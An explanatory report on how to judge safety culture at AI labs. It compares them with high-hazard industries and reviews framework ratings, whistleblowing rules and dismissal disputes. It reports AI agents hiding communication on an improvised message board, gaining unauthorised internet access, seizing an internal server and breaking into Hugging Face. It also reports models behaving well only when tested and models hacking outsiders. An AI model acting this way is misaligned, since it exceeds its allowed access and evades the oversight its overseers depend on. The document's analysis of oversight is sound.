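An assessor cannot determine from logs how an agent behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. Robinson warns that the latest models may recognise a test and behave well to score highly, then act differently in real use, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. People do this too, as the Norwegian rail managers did when a question contained the word "safety". But an interviewer can at least ask people afterwards why they answered as they did, and has some experience of judging their replies.

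### Whether trial and error has worked

Some people at the labs think the comparison with nuclear power is unnecessary because learning from deployment has served them well. Robinson partly agrees. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), and he thinks the approach worked for chatbots. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon goes further in a reply that thezvi reprints. He thinks trial and error was a "massive success", and that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, people learned this through trial and error.

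Older industries also learned by trial and error. Kroll and colleagues quote an aviation saying that checklists are "written in blood". The industry survived each crash, and investigators could study the wreckage. The same method is much riskier if one failure could be irreversible. If each launch had a 2% chance of such a failure (an invented figure), 20 launches would carry a 33% chance of at least one (1 − 0.98^20). At Robinson's pace, 20 launches take less than six years. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how bad the worst failure could be, which no culture survey can measure.

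Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, now regrets helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He still thinks companies should learn from experience what they cannot learn otherwise, but he objects to releasing products with known flaws, which "just speeds up shipping". An assessor can apply this distinction by asking a lab for the list of flaws it knew about before each launch, and for what it learned afterwards that it could not have learned earlier. If most of the later problems were already on the list, the lab was not learning much from deployment.

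### Whether a nuclear-grade culture would be enough

Mowshowitz agrees with Robinson that OpenAI's culture is broken, but thinks Robinson is asking for what labs needed six months ago. He thinks even an excellent safety culture of the ordinary kind would not be enough for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Robinson partly concedes this. He has said that making AI systems act as people intend, known as alignment, is a scientific problem rather than an engineering one, and that "we don't know how" to solve it.

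Kroll and colleagues take almost the opposite view. They think that AI researchers exaggerate how new their technology is, and that surprising behaviour is normal in any complex system. They are more convincing about a hospital's software, which has a fixed purpose, than about an agent that, unlike a valve under inspection, may recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result.

A good safety culture can't supply missing science, but it still affects what a lab does in the meantime. A lab that demanded proof of danger, as NASA's managers did over the Columbia foam strike, would release a model whenever its tests were inconclusive. A poor result from a culture assessment is more informative than a good one, because a lab that ignores faults it understands will probably mishandle those it doesn't, while a lab with excellent habits could still build something nobody knows how to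 control.

### Culture is not a component

Robinson's first proposal is that labs rely more on safety expertise from other fields. A company could recruit twenty people from airlines and nuclear plants within a year, but Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as something to install, like an operating system, a comparison they take from the sociologist Susan Silbey. Culture affects which actions people see as legitimate. It may let a junior employee challenge a senior one, but the challenge succeeds only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one.

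Engineers sometimes assign a colleague to attack a safety claim, and this can be valuable. But experiments with devil's advocates have found limited effects when the others know that the dissent is part of a procedure. A critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. A nuclear engineer newly hired by an AI lab needs the same things, so an assessor should not give the lab credit for the hire until the engineer has changed a decision.

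AI labs may find it harder to adopt routines from high-hazard industries than to hire people from them. Airlines and nuclear plants maintain their safety cultures partly through checklists and drills for hazards they understand. A lab can rehearse shutting down a runaway agent, but it cannot write a checklist for failures nobody has imagined. New recruits may also adapt to a lab's culture faster than they change it. Talking Points Memo asked whether Robinson had absorbed some of OpenAI's assumptions in his three years there.

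### Which indicators carry over

Indicators about decisions and incentives transfer best to AI labs because they depend least on the technology. Indicators that rely on a union, a regulator or a stable rulebook need a substitute.

| Indicator in older industries | Does it carry over? | What to examine at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Fate of objections | Unchanged | Each objection, from first message to launch decision |
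| Burden of proof | Unchanged | Whether missing test results have ever delayed a launch |
| Control over safety staff's pay | Unchanged | Whether managers of the product they review have a say |
| Gaps between groups in a survey | Unchanged | Safety and product staff, reported separately |
| Overdue repairs | Unchanged | Age of known faults in sandboxes and monitoring |
| Power to stop work | Unchanged, with a test | Who can stop an agent, and whether the stop worked in a drill |
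| Union relations | Needs a substitute | Terms on shares, exit agreements, references |
| Inspectors' findings | Needs a substitute | Outside evaluators' findings, and who chose the evaluators |
| Close-call reports | Needs a substitute | Logged agent incidents, and how many someone investigated |
| Accepted exceptions to a standard | Needs a substitute | Changes to tests or thresholds after an unwelcome result |
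| Interviews about daily work | Needs a substitute | Interviews, agents' logs and samples of human reviews |
| Scores from similar sites | No counterpart yet | Teams within one lab, as a partial comparison |
| Known precursors of a catastrophe | No counterpart yet | The lab's own predictions, written down in advance |
| Behaviour when nobody is checking | No counterpart yet for AI agents | Differences between test and deployment logs, as a partial check |

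An organisation that gets a bad test result can change the test instead of accepting an exception to it. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test which showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. According to Kroll and colleagues, the department then changed core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss and customers rushed to withdraw their money. An AI lab could similarly raise the score at which a model counts as dangerous just after a model exceeds the old threshold. The new threshold may be more accurate, so the assessor should check whether anyone had proposed it before the result came in.

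At Amtrak, managers didn't hear about many mistakes unless a frightened worker volunteered them. Monitoring software at an AI lab can record an agent's escape attempt without anyone reporting it, so fear is less of an obstacle to learning about close calls. But with tens of thousands of incidents, someone has to choose which to investigate. The time from a log entry to a decision by someone who can stop the work may be a better indicator of safety culture than the number of reports.

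The lack of a list of precursors is the most serious gap, because without one an assessor cannot tell which incidents deserve the most attention. A lab could start by writing down, before it trains a model, which behaviours it would treat as warnings of a much larger failure and how it would respond to them. The list might well be wrong, but an assessor could check a year later whether the lab had seen any of those behaviours and whether it had followed its plan.

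## Rating safety culture at AI labs from outside

Much of the evidence an assessor would want from an AI lab, such as the history of an objection or the bonus rules for safety staff, is in the lab's private records. Outsiders have to work with the documents it publishes, its answers to questionnaires, and disputes that reach the press or the courts. Researchers have turned this material into scores, which are a fairly reliable guide to what labs have written down but a much less reliable guide to how people there behave.

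### Grading twelve safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and twelve have since done so. SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, graded all twelve in December 2025 in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). SaferAI scored each company on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published every score with the reasons for it.

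A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the subject and 10% if it barely mentioned it. Limited information earned 25%, and a structured approach with important gaps earned 50%. Fuller treatment earned 75%, 90% or 100%. The researchers gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then checked every score for consistency.

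Three of the governance criteria concern culture:

| Criterion | What earned points | Higher scores | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone from the top | A clear commitment by leaders to managing risk | Amazon, Anthropic, G42 and xAI, 50% each | Google DeepMind and Meta, 10% each |
| Risk culture | Training and routines that make staff attend to risk | Nvidia, 75%; Anthropic and xAI, 50% each | Eight of twelve companies, 10% or less |
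| Speaking up | Anonymous channels and protection from retaliation | Anthropic and G42, 90% each; Microsoft and xAI, 75% each | OpenAI, 25%; most others, 10% or less |

The paper also reports that eight companies scored 10% or less on speaking up, but it names five with higher scores, so the true number can be at most seven. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that shared the top score on speaking up. The researchers disclose this, and readers can check the score against the published reasons.

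The reasons behind the risk-culture scores are more useful than the scores. Nvidia's framework describes regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of risk, both of which resemble the habits Weick and Sutcliffe looked for. Anthropic got its 50% for mandatory training in information security, which may do little for an engineer who doubts a launch. xAI got the same score partly because it might survey employees about future developments in AI. It has not promised to run this survey, which would collect forecasts.

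A score of 10% or less on risk culture therefore shows only that the company's framework contains little or nothing on the subject. The company may neglect risk culture, or it may have good habits that it left out of a document about dangerous capabilities. Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate companies with strong practices and sparse documents. They argue that companies ought to publish these practices anyway, which is a fair standard for judging transparency but does not make the score a measure of culture.

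High scores are uncertain too, because companies may not keep their promises. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on a wider range of evidence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this edition, its fourth, in July. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, although not every expert graded every area.

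Four governance and accountability indicators come closest to measuring safety culture. They cover the company's legal structure, how much of its whistleblowing policy it publishes, the quality of that policy, and how the company has treated people who raise concerns. The institute judged the policy's quality by scoring 29 features, such as anonymous reporting and protection for people who investigate reports, from 0 to 10. It gave 0 wherever it found no information, so a missing safeguard gets the same score as an undisclosed one.

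The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), allows a comparison over about seven months:

| Company | Governance grade, December 2025 | Governance grade, July 2026 | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 | Answered the 2026 questionnaire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | B | 5.7 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 5.4 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C− | 5.6 | Yes |
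| Meta | D | D+ | 4.7 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | D− | 0.5 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 1.0 | No |
| Z.ai | D | F | 0.0 | Yes, except on whistleblowing |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.0 | No |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | 0.5 | No |

The changes in grades are hard to interpret. DeepSeek and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, fell from D to F, although the institute found no public record of retaliation or whistleblowing at either. Two experts had left the panel and one had joined, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. Some thought there was little to evaluate at these companies, while others counted the lack of reported incidents as information. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how far the experts agreed.

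The fourth indicator, on how companies treat people who raise concerns, is the most ambitious. The institute defines good practice as at least one anonymous survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, no credible cases of retaliation in the past two years, and few leaks. None of its entries for the nine companies cites such a survey, so the evidence is mostly news reports and lawsuits, including some about dismissals and resignations.

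Ratings based on news reports favour companies that journalists rarely cover. The reports also mix safety complaints with other kinds. Google's record, for example, includes a sales employee's claim, which a tribunal later dismissed, after the employee had reported a manager's personal misconduct. A lack of leaks is hard to interpret, because staff may be afraid to speak or may have managers who deal with their concerns.

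Still, the experts found several cases in which a company's record contradicted its policy. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director. Schein advised assessors to look for this kind of mismatch. The institute warns that it may undervalue safety culture because it focuses on practices it can document.

### When two ratings disagree

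SaferAI and the institute both looked at whether staff can speak up, and they ranked OpenAI and xAI in opposite orders:

| | SaferAI, speaking up | Future of Life Institute, whistleblowing policy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25% | 5.4 out of 10 |
| xAI | 75% | 1.0 out of 10 |

The groups probably disagree mostly because they read different documents. SaferAI read only the safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework did not promise protection from retaliation, but the company has a separate policy on raising concerns, and the institute gave its provisions against retaliation full marks. xAI promised whistleblower protections in its framework but has not published a full policy, so the institute relied on the company's answers to an earlier questionnaire.

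An assessor who saw only one rating could easily have misjudged either company. Agreement between the two ratings, such as both placing Anthropic first overall, is not fully independent evidence, because SaferAI gave the institute the evidence behind its own framework ratings and both groups rely heavily on what companies choose to disclose.

### What documents do establish

Documents are better evidence about formal authority. Under OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's risks, but the company's leaders can decide without it, and the board can reverse their decision. At Google DeepMind, the index's experts could not tell which internal body, if any, could halt a deployment against the executives' wishes. An outsider can establish this much without interviewing anyone. But formal authority doesn't determine how much influence a safety group has, because leaders may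 always follow its advice even if it has no veto, or it may have a veto and never dare to use it.

Changes between versions of a framework can be even more revealing. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, whose cybersecurity test results exceeded those thresholds. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues also found that xAI had replaced "would" with "may" in many places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. They found no clear justification for such changes.

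The dates make it reasonable to ask whether the test results led xAI to drop the thresholds, but outsiders can't see whether anyone had proposed the change before the results came in.

Anthropic made a more prominent change in February 2026, when it removed its promise to pause development unilaterally if safeguards were inadequate. One of the index's experts thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The experts found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their commitments to pause. Unlike xAI, Anthropic published extensive reasons for its change, and SaferAI's researchers gave it credit for that.

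When a company drops a safety promise, the revision is direct evidence of how it ranks safety against competition, because it describes what the company would do if its rivals carried on. This is true even if the company was never going to keep the promise, in which case dropping it makes the company more honest but may not change its conduct.

### Companies that do not answer

In April 2026, the institute sent each company 35 questions, including whether staff may take concerns to regulators or journalists, which forms of retaliation company policy forbids, and whether exit agreements restrict criticism. Five companies replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. This was xAI's first refusal since the index began.

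Refusing to answer the questionnaire lowers a company's rating, because answering is one of the index's 37 indicators and the institute scores any resulting gaps as zero. A company can get credit for an unpublished policy by describing it in the questionnaire. Google DeepMind did this with its whistleblowing policy and scored 5.6, slightly more than OpenAI, which has published its policy. The institute has to assume that such answers are true.

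A company may refuse because it has something to hide, or for other reasons. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, a French company whose models users can download and modify, told AFP that the index did not suit its approach. A company might also regard the institute as an opponent. One of the index's indicators is whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, though an executive could reject that statement and still run a careful lab.

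Mistral's objection is less convincing because it doesn't apply to all the questions. Employees' ability to report a danger without losing their jobs doesn't depend on whether users can download the model. If a company refuses to answer, an assessor could ask it to answer only the questions on whistleblowing, or to give its answers to a regulator in confidence. If the company refused those requests too, there would be fewer innocent explanations for its refusal.

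### What the rules ask for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is unusual in naming risk culture as something a company should promote. Signing it is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Measure 8.3, in the chapter on safety and security, gives these examples of a healthy risk culture:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the safety framework clearly to staff.
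- Staff can communicate openly about decisions on serious risks and challenge them.
- Staff who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so, and understand the framework.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports.
- The company reminds workers of its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes it easy to find, for example on its website.
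- The company does not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about serious risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

This list is closer to a real diagnosis than the framework scores are, because it includes what staff think and whether anyone uses the channels. But outsiders can check little of it without inside access. They can see whether the policy is on the website, and they may hear of retaliation if the worker goes public. The signs are also only examples, so a company can sign the code without showing all seven.

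California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is narrower but legally binding, and took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids retaliation against a covered employee who tells the authorities that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and give the person who raised a concern monthly updates on the investigation. The Future of Life Institute lists matching provisions in an Illinois bill, SB 315.

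In California, a "covered employee" is someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This limit is important because a product engineer who notices that a test was rigged may have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. A similar definition might have excluded some of the people at Chester or on Snorre Alpha who knew most about the danger.

The law is also a reason to read zeros in the index carefully. Anthropic scored 0 on whether its policy promises people who report a concern an update within three months. SB 53 already requires monthly updates for covered employees, so the zero describes a gap in the policy's text and may not describe how Anthropic handles those reports.

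### Publishing a whistleblowing policy

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. According to a Chinese repost of an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index (*AI安全指数*), it did so only after journalists had revealed its restrictive non-disparagement clauses, and in mid-2025 it was still the only company in the index with a full public policy. A campaign then pressed the other companies to publish theirs. *Call on AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that internal channels are critical because staff will report most risks internally first. The post says it judges companies on their openness, not on the quality of their policies.

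Anthropic promised in late 2025 to release its policy and had published it by the 2026 index. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published their policies by then. Google DeepMind and Meta had described theirs in the questionnaire. Mistral states that it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel, but the institute could not find the policy.

Publishing the policy does have some value. Employees can read it without revealing to a manager that they are thinking of using it, lawyers can look for loopholes, and outsiders can compare specific promises with later events.

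But a policy only describes what should happen to a report. Amtrak had a close-call programme, and many workers were too frightened to use it. To learn whether a channel works, an outsider would need to know how many people used it, what they reported, how long investigations took, what changed as a result, and what happened to the people who reported. The institute looked for regular measurement of this kind, and all nine companies scored 0. Companies in other industries, including Microsoft, Siemens and Volkswagen, publish whistleblowing statistics every year, so confidentiality can't be a complete excuse.

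California will provide a little more information from 2027, when its attorney general must start publishing an annual summary of the reports received from covered employees. The summary will combine and anonymise the reports, which protects the people who made them but may prevent readers from comparing labs.

### One score, two cultures

An invented lab with 1,000 employees shows how much a score based on documents can leave open. Suppose that its safety framework opens with a serious statement by its leaders about the dangers of AI, mentions staff training in one vague sentence, and describes an anonymous reporting channel in detail, with protection from retaliation. On SaferAI's scale it might score:

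| Criterion | Score |
|---|---|
| Tone from the top | 50% |
| Risk culture | 10% |
| Speaking up | 90% |
| Average, with equal weights | 50% |

Two very different workplaces could have produced that document:

| Evidence missing from the document | First workplace | Second workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in the past year | 30 | 4 |
| Reports that led to a change | 18 | 0 |
| Launches delayed by a report | 2 | 0 |
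| Safety staff who feel able to raise concerns | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Other staff who feel able to raise concerns | 855 of 950 | 785 of 950 |
| All staff who feel able to raise concerns | 90% | 80% |

Both workplaces would pass the institute's 70% test, even though most of the safety staff at the second are afraid to speak. Publishing the number of reports would help, but 30 reports could also mean that the first workplace has more problems. The outcomes and the separate figure for safety staff make the difference much clearer.

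The second workplace could also raise its score without treating anyone better. If it added a page about regular safety drills and interviews with engineers, like those in Nvidia's framework, its score for risk culture might rise from 10% to 75%. That would raise its average from 50% to about 72%, even if it had not yet held a drill.

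## Conflicts between safety and commercial teams at AI labs

A lab's published policies reveal little about what happens when its safety staff and its product staff want different things. Outsiders have to piece that together from incident reports, resignations and press stories, and OpenAI and Anthropic have produced plenty of all of these since 2024. An accident investigator would grade each item before relying on it:

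- A company document is usually precise about dates and decisions, but an interested party wrote it. It is most believable where it embarrasses the company.
- An independent report is only as useful as the access its authors had and the questions the company let them ask.
- Named testimony comes from someone whom others can question and contradict. The witness may have seen only one team, or may have a grievance.
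- Unnamed sources may know more than anyone willing to be named. But readers can't tell how close they were to events, or whether several of them are repeating the same rumour.
- A claim is disputed if the two sides' accounts conflict and nobody independent has seen the evidence that would decide between them.

### Leike's resignation in 2024

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team on the safety of future AI systems, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He also said his team had been short of computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received the resources it had been promised.

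This testimony comes from a named, senior witness. The complaint about computing power is better evidence than the remark about products because it could be checked against OpenAI's usage records. Most team leaders want more resources, but this team, unusually, had a public promise of a specific share.

Other safety staff left at about the same time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that April, estimated in August that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of highly advanced AI remained (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*). He did not give each person's reasons for leaving. An investigator would need turnover figures for OpenAI's other research teams to judge how unusual these departures were.

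OpenAI had also required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which Kokotajlo refused to do, so the silence of others who left is not evidence that they were content.

### Safety programmes that stopped working

At Amtrak, workers avoided the close-call programme. At OpenAI in 2026, staff did notice the early signs of trouble, but the warnings did not lead anyone to stop the work in time. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, about the break-in at Hugging Face, gives enough dates to trace who knew what:

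- Around 26 May: An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access that it should not have.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a cybersecurity test in which agents are using the message board. On-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the test.
- 5 July: Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software server, and take it offline. The leaders responsible for incident response are still unaware of the message board.
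- 7 July: The cybersecurity tests resume.
- 11–13 July: Agents break into Hugging Face.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents may be responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

Some OpenAI staff therefore knew about the message board more than six weeks before the break-in, but the leaders who most needed to know did not. This resembles the structural secrecy that Diane Vaughan found at NASA. The admission is believable because it harms OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

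The chronology is weaker evidence of production pressure. It does not record a product team overruling a safety team, or anyone asking for the test to stop. OpenAI's account of 27 June gives no reason for the on-call advice. The staff may have been protecting a schedule, or may have seen dozens of odd but harmless alerts that month and assumed this was another. Knowing what the other June alerts were, and what staff did about them, would help to show which explanation is right.

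An independent report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), mostly concerns the agents' behaviour. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. According to the report, the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs, and could redact non-public information.

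Fortune (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. METR gives it as 26 June to 13 July, but says virtually every transcript it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. It therefore saw few, if any, transcripts from around the decision of 27 June, even though that date fell within the review period. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not confirm the chronology. It has since called for independent investigations of root causes, and The Decoder reports that these could take weeks or months.

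OpenAI's most relevant reform is that it now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That rule would probably have stopped the test on 27 June. NASA placed the burden of proof the other way when its engineers wanted images of Columbia, requiring them to prove that the images were needed. An assessor should ask how often staff have used OpenAI's rule, and how managers reacted when the alarm turned out to be false.

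OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This claim deserves less weight than the admissions because the company is judging its own fix favourably.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the company attributed the decision to competition.

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the change in a list of criticisms that thezvi reprints. He also objected to a second, weaker framework, which he thinks has no binding rules for models the company uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both as necessary for flexibility. He may be right, since a promise too rigid to keep wouldn't protect anyone. It would help to know whether Anthropic's safety staff agreed when they saw the drafts.

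Calvin's list also covers Anthropic's account of its own test incidents, in which Claude models hacked outsiders. The company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of misconfigured tests rather than evidence of misaligned goals in the models. It later walked the letter back, and Amodei, its chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled it better. These facts come from a critic, but Amodei's concession makes them more reliable.

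A wrong setting is a convenient explanation because it is easy to fix, and Weick and Sutcliffe would advise distrusting it for that reason. Anthropic deserves some credit for correcting itself. The diagnosis depends on whether the researchers who had examined the tests approved the letter before it went out. If they had objected and somebody sent it anyway, the letter would be good evidence of a conflict between safety and the company's public image.

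### Relations between staff and management

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers after an inquiry into a leak. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the inquiry followed a September article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, which was said to make the model's reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI suspected the three of passing details to an outside researcher who had also worked on the METR investigation. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones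 and saw that some had set their messages to this person to disappear. A week later, managers fired them in separate meetings held at the same time.

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports. The company denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns. It has described a "pattern of misconduct" but has not published details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

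The researchers deny leaking anything. Korbak wrote that he received no written reasons and was told only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which it was his job to do, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The three also wrote to the board's safety committee that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to it for work, and said she had been unable to get the IT department to remove that access.

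Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on these issues, thinks OpenAI's stated reasons for dismissing three employees were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person. He also points out that OpenAI later mentioned a larger breach of trust without saying what it was. The three had been pressing the company to keep its models' reasoning visible, so dismissing them removed some of the internal pressure to do so.

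Other evidence favours OpenAI. All three fired staffers had posted publicly about safety for weeks, and Balesni had put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The company had a plausible reason to look for a leak, and it may have legal or security reasons for not publishing what it found.

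Both accounts could be honest if OpenAI enforced a real rule more strictly against people it already considered a nuisance. An investigator could test this by finding other employees who had mishandled similar information but had not campaigned about safety. If those employees only got a warning, the safety work probably contributed to the dismissal, but if they lost their jobs too, OpenAI's account becomes much more credible.

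Whatever the motive, the lack of detail is a problem for safety reporting. Colleagues who don't know which message broke the rules can't know what is safe to tell an auditor. Wang said she feared that employees would now be too afraid to be frank with auditors. She has a grievance, but METR could check her prediction by comparing how many staff approached its researchers before and after October. California's whistleblower law may not reassure employees, because it protects reports to the authorities and METR is a private organisation.

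Anthropic has dealt with the same difficulty by writing down what staff may share. It agreed in October to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's, and told its employees to share information with them except in listed categories. A clear list protects both the company's secrets and the people who talk to auditors. However, one excluded category is the design of models, and the three researchers at OpenAI were worried about a design that would make models harder to monitor. Under Anthropic's rule, a researcher with that worry would know not to share it, so METR might never hear about it.

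### Inconsistent views of the danger

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be solved, and others wanted training to stop. Staff with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees felt that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

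Mills had more than two dozen sources, all unnamed. That is a lot for a news story, but they were not a random sample, and Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees. A general fear about executives is also much harder to check than a claim that executives approved a particular model over a written objection.

An open letter calling for slower development is better evidence that the worry is widespread. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed it in July, according to KJZZ. The signatories were also self-selected, but readers know how many there were and what they asked for.

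The executives' public statements suggest that they see the danger. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September over his concerns. Amodei responded with an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. When Anthropic listed its shares in November, he promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on development.

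The disagreement may be about how much to slow down. Amodei compared Anthropic to a driver who used to do 60 miles an hour, could now do 200, and might choose 90. At 90, the company would still be going 50% faster than before. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. An executive can sincerely call that pacing because the company could have gone even faster, while a safety researcher sees only that there is less time for each check.

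Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, adds that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. The claim is based on accounts from three former employees and two other people familiar with the company. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and people at the centre. Most of the early employees came from the AI safety community, and a workforce of more than 5,000 is unlikely to be equally committed to safety. The hiring figures don't show whether the newer staff have more influence over launches.

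Some evidence also points to the opposite problem, too much agreement. NDTV's opinion column *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* relays former employees' remarks that colleagues found it hard to contradict the company's prevailing view on existential risk. Ivan Vendrov, who held a junior job at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, felt that the company was putting too much effort into commercial uses such as customer support. He recalls persuasive arguments that he could never win, but also says leaders could be receptive to criticism, according to NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months*. These accounts are compatible, because managers can listen to objections without changing their decisions.

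### Decisions that cost the labs something

An investigator who collected only complaints would get a one-sided picture. Amodei answered Calvin's list with his own, which includes decisions that plausibly cost Anthropic a lot of money. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but delayed their general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks the delay used up much of a lead of several months. Anthropic also blocks so many biology questions that competitors mention the restrictions in their sales pitches.

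This testimony comes from a named person with a stake in the matter, but outsiders can check some of it, including the release dates and the biologists' complaints. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter, accepts that the decisions were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Anthropic also told Mills that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security, but only the company can confirm the delay or its length.

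OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that the model was unreliable and often ignored instructions, The Standard reports. Giving up a flagship product is expensive, but a company that cared only about revenue might have made the same decision, because customers don't want a model that ignores instructions. OpenAI also launched a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, that week, which presumably reduced the loss.

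OpenAI's halt on 25 July is similarly ambiguous. The company stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible for the break-in, and of models derived from it. It had never intended to release that model, so the halt set back its research but not its sales. By then Hugging Face and the public also knew about the attack, so continuing would have been hard to defend.

A costly decision is the best evidence that an organisation prioritises safety if managers expected the loss, the danger was still uncertain, and nobody outside was pressing them. By those criteria, the delay to Mythos is stronger evidence than the July halt. But Calvin and Amodei both chose their examples to support an argument, so comparing the length of their lists cannot replace examining a random sample of decisions.

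Internal documents could answer most of the questions that remain:

| Question | Grade of the public evidence | Document that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI's Superalignment team get its 20%? | Named testimony and a press report | Computing use by team, 2023–24 |
| Why did the test continue on 27 June? | Company document, against the company's interest | The on-call log and messages from that day |
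| Did Anthropic's safety staff support the new pause policy? | Company document for the change; none for their views | Their comments on the drafts |
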